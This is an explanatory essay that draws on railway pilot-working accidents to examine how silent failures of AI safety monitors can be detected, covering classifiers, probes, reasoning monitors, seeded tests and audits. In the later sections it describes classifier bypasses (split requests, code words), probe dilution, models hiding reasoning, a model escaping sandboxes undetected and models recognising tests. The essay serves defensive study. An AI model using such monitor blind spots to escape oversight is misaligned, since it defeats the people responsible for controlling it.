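The signaller and the technician each fill in their own copy of form RT3186 at each stage. The signaller must make sure that the affected line is clear before asking for the release, and that no train is moving or signalled in the interlocking area before the technician starts. If the release frees a route, the signaller must also make sure, before each train passes, that a physical lock secures any points the circuit normally locks electrically.

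Releasing the signal itself is banned because every driver would then see an ordinary green light with one of its conditions missing, until somebody remembered to restore the control. The ban is inconvenient, since releasing the signal would let trains run normally without a pilot. The pilot's authority, by contrast, covers one train at a time and has to be given again for the next.

A driver sent past a signal at danger has to trust that somebody checked the points, because there is no cleared signal to prove that they are right. Since December 2025, RSSB has required a signaller who can clear the signal into the single line to do so, even during working by pilot, because this helps to confirm that the route is correct. The signaller may be able to do this when the pilot is there because of an obstruction, or when a repaired circuit is working again but the pilot has not yet withdrawn. The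 driver then needs both the cleared signal and the pilot's authority.

Some signals can show part of the evidence with a proceed-on-sight authority, which is a pair of flashing white lights. The lights mean that the equipment has failed but the points are in the correct position, and that the train may proceed at caution. In the formula, this authority keeps the part of P that concerns the points and omits A.

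### One failure, hour by hour

This example uses an invented ten-kilometre branch with one passenger train an hour. The train leaves the junction on the hour, takes 15 minutes to reach the terminus, waits there for ten minutes and is back at the junction at 40 minutes past. Section A, at the junction, is 200 metres long.

| Time | What happens | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Train returns from the branch, but A stays occupied | |
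| 09:42 | Signaller keeps the signal at danger and reports the failure; platform staff see the tail lamp | Train Register |
| 09:50 | Operations manager appoints a pilot who is 45 minutes away by road; Operations Control calls a technician | |
| 10:00 | Train cannot leave | |
| 10:35 | Pilot arrives and agrees the arrangements with the signaller | |
| 10:45 | Pilot dictates the form | RT3154, RT3155 |
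| 10:55 | Signaller checks the points on the panel and gives permission; pilot briefs the driver | |
| 11:00 | Train passes the signal at danger, with the pilot aboard, and crosses A at caution | Train Register |
| 11:03 | Driver reports that the line is clear | Train Register |
| 11:40 | Train returns complete | Train Register |
| 12:00 | Train makes its next round trip, with the pilot | Train Register |
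| 13:00 | Train leaves again, with the pilot | Train Register |
| 13:20 | Technician repairs a broken wire; A reads clear | Train Register |
| 13:40 | Train returns complete | Train Register |
| 13:45 | Pilot withdraws the arrangements | Forms cancelled |
| 14:00 | Train leaves on a green signal | |

The railway lost one of the four departures scheduled during the failure, only because it had to wait for the pilot. Once the pilot arrived, the trains ran on time, because the branch could hold only one train anyway and the 20 minutes at the junction left enough time for the briefing. If the pilot had been 90 minutes away, the railway would have lost the 11:00 too, or half the departures.

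A busier branch would also lose capacity while the pilot was working. Suppose the train turns round at the junction in five minutes, making each cycle 45 minutes, and the pilot's procedure adds another five. Over 12 hours, the maximum falls from 16 round trips to 14. A railway that wants to reduce disruption from these failures should therefore look first at where its pilots are based, and then at how fast they can brief a driver.

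The most dangerous moment is 13:20, when the repair makes A read clear while the train is standing at the terminus. B also reads clear and the points are right, so only F can hold the signal at danger. F has been 0 since the 09:00 departure, because A never cleared when that train came back at 09:40 and so the last step of the release sequence was not completed.

If the interlocking is designed to wait indefinitely for the missing step, the repair supplies that step, F goes to 1, and the signal can clear with a train on the branch. A careful design cancels a half-finished sequence as soon as another train occupies B, so F stays at 0 until the 13:40 return completes a new one. Under either design, the pilot's form protects the train, because no other train may enter without the pilot, who is at the terminus.

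### Resetting an axle counter

Suppose instead that an axle counter covers the whole branch. The train returning at 09:40 has eight axles, but the sensor counts only seven as it leaves the branch. The count stays at one, so the branch shows as occupied. As with a stuck track circuit, the signaller normally needs an examination and a pilot.

The 11:00 train can be used to examine the line. The count rises from one to nine as the train enters the branch and returns to one as it leaves, and the driver reports that the whole branch is clear. Once the train is back at the junction and the signal is at danger, the signaller can complete the reset under regulation 21 of TS11, following the signal box instructions. If the counter then works correctly, the pilot can withdraw before the 12:00 departure without any wiring repair.

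A reset corrects the count after somebody has examined the line, so it differs from the kind of release that regulation 4.1 forbids, which would let the signal clear while the count was still wrong. If the signaller reset the counter too early, at 11:20, with the train still at the terminus, the count would go to zero and the signal could clear for a second train. The error might go unnoticed until the first train headed back towards the junction and eight axles left a section that the counter had recorded as empty.

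## How pilot working has gone wrong

In November 2008, a freight train derailed in Somerset on points that the signaller had not moved, although a pilot had authorised the train correctly. Pilot working had kept other trains off the line but did not protect the route. In March 2013, a passenger train entered a line near the Irish border with no pilot present, at the pilot's own request, so pilot working no longer controlled which trains could enter.

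### East Somerset Junction, 2008

The Merehead Quarry branch is a single track that joins the main line from Reading to Taunton at East Somerset Junction. Signallers at Westbury, about 11 miles away, controlled the junction and the branch. Track circuits covered the branch, so it was not a one-train line, but the same module of the Rule Book governed pilot working there. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the events of the night in *Derailment of two locomotives at East Somerset Junction* (2009).

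At about 23:00 on Sunday 9 November, a 650-volt power cable failed near the quarry. On the branch and part of the main line, the signals went dark, every track circuit showed occupied, and the signallers could no longer move the points. These were right-side failures, since drivers must treat a dark signal as red. At 00:25 technicians replaced a blown fuse, which restored the main line but not the branch. A 4,505-tonne train with 43 loaded wagons was waiting to leave the quarry.

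Pilot working did not begin until 02:15, more than three hours after the failure. Network Rail had to send an operations manager from Swindon to act as pilot. He secured one set of points at the junction by hand and then went to the quarry, where the train had to back into a siding before pulling forward onto the branch. Some of the points there had to lie one way for the first move and the other way for the second, and he wound them by hand each time. The signaller gave him the right instructions for all these steps. The train left at about 02:20, and the pilot stayed behind, as the rules allowed on this branch.

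The signal at the start of the route through the junction had no power, so the signaller could not use the interlocking to set the whole route. Each of the three sets of points along the route needed separate attention.

| Points | Power | How to set them | Position when the train arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 946, where the branch divides | Off | Pilot winds and secures them by hand | Correct |
| 945 | On | Signaller turns a switch on the panel | Correct already |
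| 943, at the main line | On | Signaller turns a switch on the panel | Wrong |

The two ends of 943 points moved together. One end was a set of trap points, which derail a train that comes off the branch without a route, to keep it away from trains on the main line. The points were still set for main line traffic, and the signaller did not move them.

The repair at 00:25 may have made this mistake easier, because once the power came back at the main line, the railway relied on the pilot alone to remember a switch. If the power had still been off there, he would have had to wind 943 points by hand and secure them, as he did with 946.

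The signaller could not follow the train along the branch, because every track circuit there already showed occupied. He first saw it at about 02:38, when it reached a working circuit beyond 946 points, and he then realised that 943 points were in the wrong position. He could not move them, because the interlocking had just locked them as the train approached. He could have corrected them with one switch at any time in the previous 18 minutes.

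He had no way to call the driver directly, so he telephoned the control office in Swindon and asked for an emergency radio call. He gave the train's number as 1A91 instead of 7A91, and the controller had to ring back to check. Meanwhile, the driver had slowed to 10.5 mph and was looking for the next signal, which the signaller had cleared for him. The driver saw the points from about 20 metres away and braked, but both locomotives derailed. When the emergency call went out, the driver was already reporting the derailment to the signaller by mobile phone. RAIB concluded that the wrong number made no difference, because such a heavy train could not have stopped in the distance left.

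The driver was shaken but unhurt. The trap points had stopped the train from running onto the main line, but the locomotives came to rest close enough to obstruct one of its tracks. No other train was nearby.

### One train, wrong route

The pilot's part of the procedure worked. Nobody sent a second train onto the branch, even though the track circuits could not have detected one there. But the pilot's authority only covers which train may use the line. The signaller was responsible for setting the route, and had a route-setting card that lists the correct position of each set of points between two signals. The Rule Book required him to set the points as listed on the card, check them on the panel, and ask a competent person, if one was present, to check them too. He found the right card but did not use it, and could not explain why.

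A signaller at Lostwithiel in Cornwall had made the same kind of mistake five years earlier. During pilot working in November 2003, he authorised a passenger train to pass a red signal while one set of points was in the wrong position. The driver noticed and stopped before reaching them.

RAIB judged that fatigue had probably affected the signaller at Westbury. His roster alternated between six-hour shifts that ended at midnight and twelve-hour shifts that ended at 06:00, so the times he slept kept changing. Covering for absent colleagues had raised his working time over four weeks from 174 hours to 238.5 and cut his days off from twelve to six. His score for that night on an index that estimates fatigue from working hours was 48.5, above the recommended limit of 45 for night shifts.

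After a derailment near Westbury in 2005, Network Rail's investigator had already suggested that this roster's alternating shifts might lead to fatigue and recommended reviewing them. A Network Rail panel rejected the recommendation.

The signaller was also alone. His colleague had gone off duty at midnight, as usual. He could have asked the colleague to stay, but few trains were due and he thought he could cope. RAIB considered it likely that a second signaller would have spotted the mistake. Under the Westbury roster, no other competent person was there to make the Rule Book's last check during the hours when a signaller was likely to be most tired.

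Many signal boxes have only one signaller on duty, so RAIB did not recommend a second person everywhere. It asked Network Rail to develop a way for people working alone to check their own actions, and to decide when a second person must confirm them.

### Dundalk to Newry, 2013

The Irish incident happened during single line working, a related procedure for a double line. When one track is blocked, trains in both directions share the other, and a pilot controls access to it. In this case, flooding had closed one track between Dundalk, in the Republic of Ireland, and Newry, in Northern Ireland. Train detection had not failed. The open track had signals for running trains both ways, but the railways had never commissioned them.

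Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit (RAIU) investigated the case in *Operating irregularity during Single Line Working between Dundalk and Newry* (2014). The pilot was a Northern Ireland signaller with seven years' experience in the signal box. He was certified to act as a pilot but had never done so, and he did not know the line south of the border.

He rode the first train from Newry to Dundalk, expecting it to continue to Dublin. He planned to return on the 07:35 from Dublin. As they approached Dundalk, the driver told him that their train was going back north empty. Colleagues had mentioned this, but he had not taken it in.

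At Dundalk he found confused passengers changing trains and no station staff to help. The mobile phone he had borrowed from a station inspector kept ringing with calls for the inspector. He could not reach his own signal box on it because the stored number lacked the international prefix and the phone kept losing reception.

Under the rules, the pilot could simply have instructed the empty train's driver in person, sent that train ahead, and waited to ride on the Dublin train behind it. Instead he boarded the empty train and told the signaller in Dublin to send the other one after him. A pilot needs the signaller's permission for each movement, so this reversed their roles. The signaller, who had no practical experience of single line working either, repeated the instruction back and followed it. Repeating a message can catch a misheard word, but the signaller had heard correctly, and both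 men were wrong about the rules.

The signals still worked normally for northbound trains, so no red signal held the train at Dundalk, though one would have after a track circuit failure. The signaller had not put a reminder appliance on the control, and he cleared the signal without telling the driver that a pilot was in charge of the line. The train left at 08:39.

A signaller at Portadown, in Northern Ireland, had just phoned to say that the train must not go without the pilot, but the route was already set. The Dublin signaller then tried to phone the pilot instead of stopping the train. Another Portadown signaller saw the train on his panel at 08:43, asked a manager what to do, and stopped it at 08:55, about 800 metres short of Newry.

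Working signals kept the two northbound trains apart. A southbound train would have been more dangerous, and the pilot planned to bring one, the 08:00 from Belfast, over the same track after getting off at Newry. His arrival there should have meant that no northbound train was still on the line, but one was. The signallers discovered this in time because the track circuits were working.

RAIU identified classroom-only training as the underlying factor. Trainees in Northern Ireland worked through simulated exercises at their desks, and those in the Republic learned from slides and flip charts. Neither the pilot nor the Dublin signaller had gone beyond this classroom training, so RAIU recommended a review of training on both railways. It also recommended that the railways consider commissioning the two-way signals, which would remove the need for a pilot.

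### Why the fallback is weaker than the signalling

The interlocking normally catches a signaller's mistakes about the route. Suppose signallers overlook a set of points on one route in 500, and the interlocking fails to catch one such mistake in a million. A train would get a clear signal over wrongly set points once in 500 million routes.

These figures are invented, and multiplying them only makes sense while the interlocking is working. At East Somerset Junction, losing a single cable removed the check on the route, the signaller's view of the train, and the signal he could have used to stop it. Without that check, the chance of a wrong route in the invented example goes back up to one in 500. A second signaller who caught nine mistakes in ten would reduce it to one in 5,000, which is still 100,000 times higher than with the signalling working.

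RAIB found eight incidents between 2002 and 2008, including one at East Somerset Junction, in which fatigue may have affected a signaller. In most of them the signalling was already degraded, and RAIB concluded that they would not have happened if it had been working normally. Tired signallers presumably make similar mistakes on ordinary nights, but the interlocking corrects them without anyone noticing.

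The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are often badly placed to take over from automatic equipment. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people to deal with what they cannot automate, including breakdowns. The equipment does the work on ordinary days, so people get little practice, their manual skills deteriorate, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

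She also argued that people who learn a process only in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. This fits Dundalk closely. The pilot had passed his assessments, but he lost track of the procedure when an unexpected train appeared. He had never had the chance to acquire the skill, so he could not have lost it through disuse.

Her argument about disuse fits the Somerset derailment less well than it first seems to. The signaller had rarely introduced pilot working and had never practised on the simulators at Reading and Bristol, yet he directed the pilot's complicated work at the quarry without a mistake. He went wrong with the route-setting cards, which were more familiar to him because he had used them in three incidents since February 2007. RAIB listed the lack of simulator practice as an observation, not a cause. Fatigue and the lack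 of a second check explain the derailment better.

The pilot's paperwork mistake is more likely to reflect how rarely the procedure is used. He left the list of signals to ignore off the driver's ticket, and the driver wrote his own list on the back. The omission did not cause the derailment, but the railway companies' own investigation recommended retraining the pilot on setting up the procedure and completing the forms.

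Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. The cable fault was obvious because the signals went dark and the panel filled with false occupations. Everyone knew within minutes that they needed the fallback, but they still set the route wrongly three hours later.

To keep up operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A railway can hardly switch off its signalling for practice, so it has to use simulators and drills. RAIB recommended that signallers practise pilot working and other rare situations at regular intervals, instead of waiting until the end of a three-year assessment cycle. After Dundalk, the two Irish railways planned a joint exercise that would include unplanned events. These matter because, as Bainbridge pointed out, written procedures cannot cover every possibility,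 and operators have to fill in the gaps. People who review an AI system's actions only when its monitor fails would also need drills to keep up their skills.

### How often pilot working fails

These cases do not give a failure rate. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, and neither RAIB nor RAIU counted how often railways use a pilot without trouble.

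The error rate depends heavily on that missing number. RAIB's report includes two route errors during British pilot working in the six years from 2003 to 2008, at Lostwithiel and East Somerset Junction. If signallers introduced pilot working 50 times a year, the rate would be one error in 150 uses. At 1,000 times a year, it would be one in 3,000. There may also have been more errors, because RAIB found the Lostwithiel error while searching for cases involving tired signallers, and that search would have missed a similar mistake by a well-rested signaller.

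There is even less evidence from Ireland. RAIU found that a different pilot had followed the rules on the same line the day before, and neither railway had a record of a similar incident. But both railways rarely used single line working, so we can infer little from the lack of recorded incidents.

In *Human Reliability Analysis in Support of Risk Assessment for Positive Train Control*, Wreathall, Roth and colleagues (2003) estimated how often people made mistakes in comparable work on an American freight line between Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Augusta, Georgia. Most of the line had no signals, and a dispatcher authorised each train by radio to enter one or more sections, called blocks.

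| Error | Estimated average rate |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher's mistake puts a train in a block without authority | 3.5 per million block boundaries |
| Train crew's mistake does the same | 3.3 per million block boundaries |
| Train approaches hand-set points in the wrong position | 1.3 per 10,000 trains |

A train crossing 19 block boundaries, roughly the length of the line, would have about a one in 15,000 chance of entering a block wrongly because of a dispatcher's error. Its chance of meeting wrongly set points would be about twice that, at one in 7,700. This is consistent with Somerset and Lostwithiel, where the pilot procedure kept trains apart but people set the route wrongly.

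Drivers could not reliably catch these errors. Crews said that when travelling south at normal speed, they could not see seven of the ten sets of hand-operated points in time to stop. For the other three, Wreathall and colleagues estimated an average 0.22 chance of stopping in time. If every set is equally likely to be wrong, a southbound driver would avoid only about 7% of wrongly set points. Below 10 mph, they estimated only a one in 10,000 chance of failing to stop, but they assumed that the crew expected to turn into a siding. The driver in Somerset was going barely faster than 10 mph and still ran onto the points, in the dark, while looking for a signal beyond them.

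The American rates are probably too favourable for pilot working, because those dispatchers and crews used their procedure every day. The rates also depend heavily on judgement. The line had no recorded case of a crew running past its authority between 1992 and 2000, so railway staff, union representatives, officials and researchers at a workshop estimated how many had gone unrecorded. They settled on three to six in ten years, and the crew's rate in the table comes from that estimate.

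Other published figures have similar weaknesses. Feldmann, Hammerl and Schwartz (2008), in *Questioning Human Error Probabilities in Railways*, cite a comparison of two methods for estimating the chance that a driver fails to check a signal. One gave 0.286 and the other 0.00159, a 180-fold difference. They also found that German analysts often assigned a probability of one in 1,000 to any human error, a figure that began as a hypothetical value in an example calculation. Most of the values in a more sophisticated set came from nuclear power plants.

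Routine work is easier to measure because data build up quickly. Train drivers pass signals all day, and *At the limit?* uses live data from thousands of British signals to put their reliability near the accepted limits of human performance. For tasks without such data, Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2013) offer a method designed for railways in *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification*, but an estimate for pilot working would still need to be checked against real cases.

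Railways could collect those cases. In Britain, they could count uses of pilot working from the RT3154 forms that pilots complete. Errors would be harder to count, because staff would have to report mistakes that did no harm, such as a driver stopping just short of wrongly set points.

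## Finding out that a learned monitor has failed

A signaller can ask for a pilot only after somebody decides that train detection has failed. Somebody must likewise notice that a learned monitor has failed, and some failures make this easy. If the monitor crashes, its scores stop arriving, and if it starts flagging one harmless action in ten, it overwhelms the reviewers within the hour. Both are right-side failures, provided that the system stops when a score is missing. But when the monitor fails to flag a harmful action, there is no such warning.

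Nobody has a good general figure for how often this happens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The evidence so far varies with what the monitor reads.

### Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

A classifier is a model trained to sort text, here into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to stop people getting a language model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One scores users' requests and the other scores the model's answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part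 of one) and cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It invited 405 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The safeguards they tested were a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version refused over 95% of attacks it had not seen in training, while the model without safeguards refused 14%. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

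*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers in Anthropic's next round of testing. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words that made sense only when read with the question. The text each classifier checked looked innocent on its own and got a low score, so the miss was silent.

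The new system reads each answer together with its question. To save money, a linear probe scores all traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to determine whether to refuse. Anthropic ran it on live traffic for a month without letting it refuse anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers, people hired to attack a system, made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability.

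False alarms from a classifier like this are easy to notice. A jump in refusals from 0.05% to 0.5% would show up in the traffic figures the same day, and users would complain. But users who get a dangerous answer past the classifier have no reason to report it, so its misses can go unnoticed.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe uses numbers that the watched model computes anyway, so running it on every token takes very little extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at the AI company Reflection AI to detect people using its model for cyberattacks. Its alarm threshold was set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult conversations. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. With the probe running on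 one extra GPU, the system's output fell by 0.6%.

These figures depend on labels from another language model, which worked through a fixed set of policy questions. Where it was unsure, it could follow both branches, and it left the passage unlabelled if they led to different verdicts. The test therefore excludes the most ambiguous passages, where the probe presumably makes more mistakes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious silent failure in probes being prepared for Google's Gemini models, where probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. For the simplest kind of probe, much of the problem comes from averaging the score over all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, harmless text scores −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above 0. With 100 harmless tokens around the passage,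 the average is 2 and the alarm goes off. In a document of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.94 and the alarm does not go off.

One of the replacements Kramár and colleagues designed uses the highest token score instead of the average, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini, though the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

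A probe also depends on the particular model it reads. If developers retrain that model, the numbers inside it may no longer mean the same thing. The old probe will still run and return a score between 0 and 1, so nothing looks broken until somebody tests it.

### Models that read another model's reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can find things that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports tests in which openly available models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its answer did not, so a monitor that reads only answers would miss it. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it, so a monitor that reads both would miss it too.

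The benefit varies between models. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that access to the reasoning raised the share of hidden side tasks that monitors caught by over 50 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5, but by much less for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitors had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. They already caught Claude very often without any reasoning, so there was less room to improve.

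The monitor's developers can see at once if the reasoning text stops arriving, but not if it arrives without the steps that mattered, and this second failure is becoming more likely. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

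AISI summarised the work on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the main figures the next day:

- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones. They still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
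- In a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can do), 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The 45% sandbox figure comes from the weakest sandbox tested. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of this model's runs. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16 runs in 100 ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

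OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some changes in architecture and better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, improve what a model can work out without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that other models generated can both make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

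Developers can measure how readable and how honest a model's reasoning is, but good scores on those measures don't guarantee that the monitor works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this point and treats the monitor's detection rate as the ultimate indicator. That rate is a lagging indicator, because somebody has to know which cases were dangerous before anyone can measure it.

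### Seeded cases

The most direct test is to give the monitor cases already known to be dangerous. The developer sends each case along the same path as live traffic, with the action disconnected so that it can't do harm, and records whether the monitor raises an alarm. This is equivalent to laying a resistor across the rails to imitate a train.

Suppose the monitor flags all n cases. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

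**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. No misses in 300 cases therefore puts the miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A monitor that misses 1% of cases would still pass such a test one time in twenty. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 cases without a miss. If each case takes 20 minutes to write by hand, one person would need more than five years to write them all.

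The 3 becomes 4.7 if the monitor misses one case, 6.3 if it misses two and 10.5 if it misses five. One miss in 300 cases therefore gives a bound of 1.6%.

The same arithmetic shows that a small number of failures can prove little. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column below applies the formula to their counts.

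| System | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The system with the probe has the lowest measured rate, about a quarter of the oldest system's. But the upper bound on its rate is higher than the oldest system's measured rate, so based on these counts alone, the two could be equally weak. The real uncertainty is even larger because one attacker's queries tend to resemble each other.

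Seeded cases have the same problem if a developer makes them in bulk. Suppose a language model writes 300 cases by rewording ten originals 30 times each. If the monitor treats every version of an original alike, the 300 cases are equivalent to ten tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

### Why seeded cases say little about unfamiliar ones

The bound only covers the kinds of danger that the developer sampled. Suppose that 90% of real dangerous actions resemble the seeded cases, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 10% are of a kind nobody thought of, and the monitor misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. Raising the number of seeded cases from 300 to 30,000 would make the estimate of the 1% much more precise, but the developer would still know nothing about the 60%.

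At Fort Totten, a crew tested the faulty track circuit at the one position where it reliably detected a train. A developer can easily make the same mistake by drawing seeded cases from the monitor's training data, or from attacks that earlier versions already blocked. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) raises the related objection that planted errors need not look like the errors models make.

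Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to Cunningham and colleagues' two-classifier system, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, such jailbreaks should turn up less than once in 190,000 queries. That was correct for the participants, but expert attackers outside the programme were a different population, and they found some universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

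Some seeded tests also ask a model to misbehave, so that the monitor has something realistic to catch. The model may then notice that it is in a test. 凤凰网 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in a test before its release. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored. A monitor's catch rate on such runs may therefore be higher or lower than on ordinary work.

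Seeded cases are still worth running because they are good for detecting change. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 standard cases last month and catches 80 this month, something has gone wrong with it, even if neither figure is a good estimate of its real miss rate.

### Random audits by people

An audit can find dangers that nobody thought to seed. Reviewers take a random sample of actions that the monitor passed and judge them without seeing the monitor's scores. This is difficult because dangerous actions are rare.

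The system from the background section performs a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous. The monitor misses five of these and passes about 990,000 actions in all. If reviewers check 1,000 passed actions a day, which is full-time work for about ten people, they will find a miss about once every 200 days. Even if the monitor stopped catching anything dangerous, they would need about ten days on average to find the first case.

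A clean audit can also miss many dangerous actions. If reviewers check 3,000 passed actions and find nothing dangerous, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If the monitor passes 990,000 actions a day, up to 990 of them could still be dangerous.

Reviewers can find misses faster by sampling high-scoring actions more heavily. Suppose four of the five daily misses are among the 10,000 passed actions with the highest scores. Checking 500 of those each day would find a miss about every five days. The reviewers should spend the rest of their time on a sample from all passed actions, because checking only the highest scores would miss a dangerous action that scored 0.03.

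Having other models do the audit would be much cheaper, but the evidence on how well they do it is discouraging. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a panel of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The panel could see the code, the reasoning, the answer and a correct reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the panel agreed on only four. When the researchers required the panel to quote evidence from the code, it instead labelled almost nothing correct.

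The human reviewers were more reliable than the panel, but they still disagreed on some analyses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, two people who judged the same analyses scored 0.56 with each other, while the panel scored about 0.15 with either of them. An audit with a single reviewer will therefore miss some dangers too. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the dangerous actions they check, the 200 days in the example become about 285.

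### Disagreement between monitors

A developer can also run two monitors on the same traffic and have people check whatever either one flags. If one monitor passes a dangerous action that the other flags, this check reveals a miss that the developer would not otherwise have known about.

The overlap gives an estimate of what both monitors missed. Suppose monitor X catches 80 dangerous actions in a day and monitor Y catches 70, with 56 caught by both. X caught 56 of Y's 70, or 80%. If X is equally good at catching the actions Y missed, its 80 catches are 80% of the total, so there were 100 dangerous actions. Together the monitors caught 94, so six got past both.

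This estimate is too low if the monitors miss the same dangerous actions, as models with similar training may. If there were another 20 dangerous actions that neither monitor could recognise, all three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be six. In Li and colleagues' test, the panel unanimously approved an analysis that blamed a buffer overflow on a nonexistent mechanism. Disagreement between monitors is therefore a good reason to investigate an action, but agreement is only weak evidence that the action is safe.

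Pairing monitors that work in different ways helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on red-teamers' attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

Anthropic's production system combines a probe and a classifier, but it would not normally reveal when the probe misses a dangerous exchange, because an exchange that the probe gives a low score never reaches the classifier. Sending the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe passes would fix this. It would add about a sixth to the classifier's work, since the classifier already processes 5.5% of the traffic.

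A monitor can also compare a model's written reasoning with its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any divergence, since the answer may omit something.

### Changes in the inputs

In Sydney, signallers must distrust a track circuit after 72 hours without traffic, even if it has not missed a train. Developers can likewise decide in advance when to distrust a monitor. Given the results on Gemini, they should distrust a probe on an input of 100,000 tokens if it was tested only on inputs of up to 10,000. They should also distrust any probe after changing the model it reads, until it passes its seeded tests again.

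Other changes need continuous measurement. The developer can record the length and language of inputs, which tools the system uses, how much reasoning it writes, and the distribution of the monitor's scores. If a monitor that normally flags 1% of actions flags only 0.3% one week, the system may be doing safer work, or the monitor may have stopped recognising something. The developer can't tell which from these figures, but can use them to decide when to run more seeded cases and audits.

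A drop in alarms is easy to overlook because it looks like good news and means less work for the reviewers, who are most likely to notice it.

This method cannot detect a rare new danger. If ten actions in a million are of a kind new to the monitor, no average will change enough for anyone to notice.

### Heartbeat checks

A heartbeat check sends the monitor an obviously dangerous case at fixed intervals, which should trigger an alarm every time. It catches a monitor that has crashed, loaded the wrong version, lost its connection or had its threshold changed by mistake. If a system performs a million actions a day and the check runs every minute, at most about 700 actions go unprotected before the check reveals the fault.

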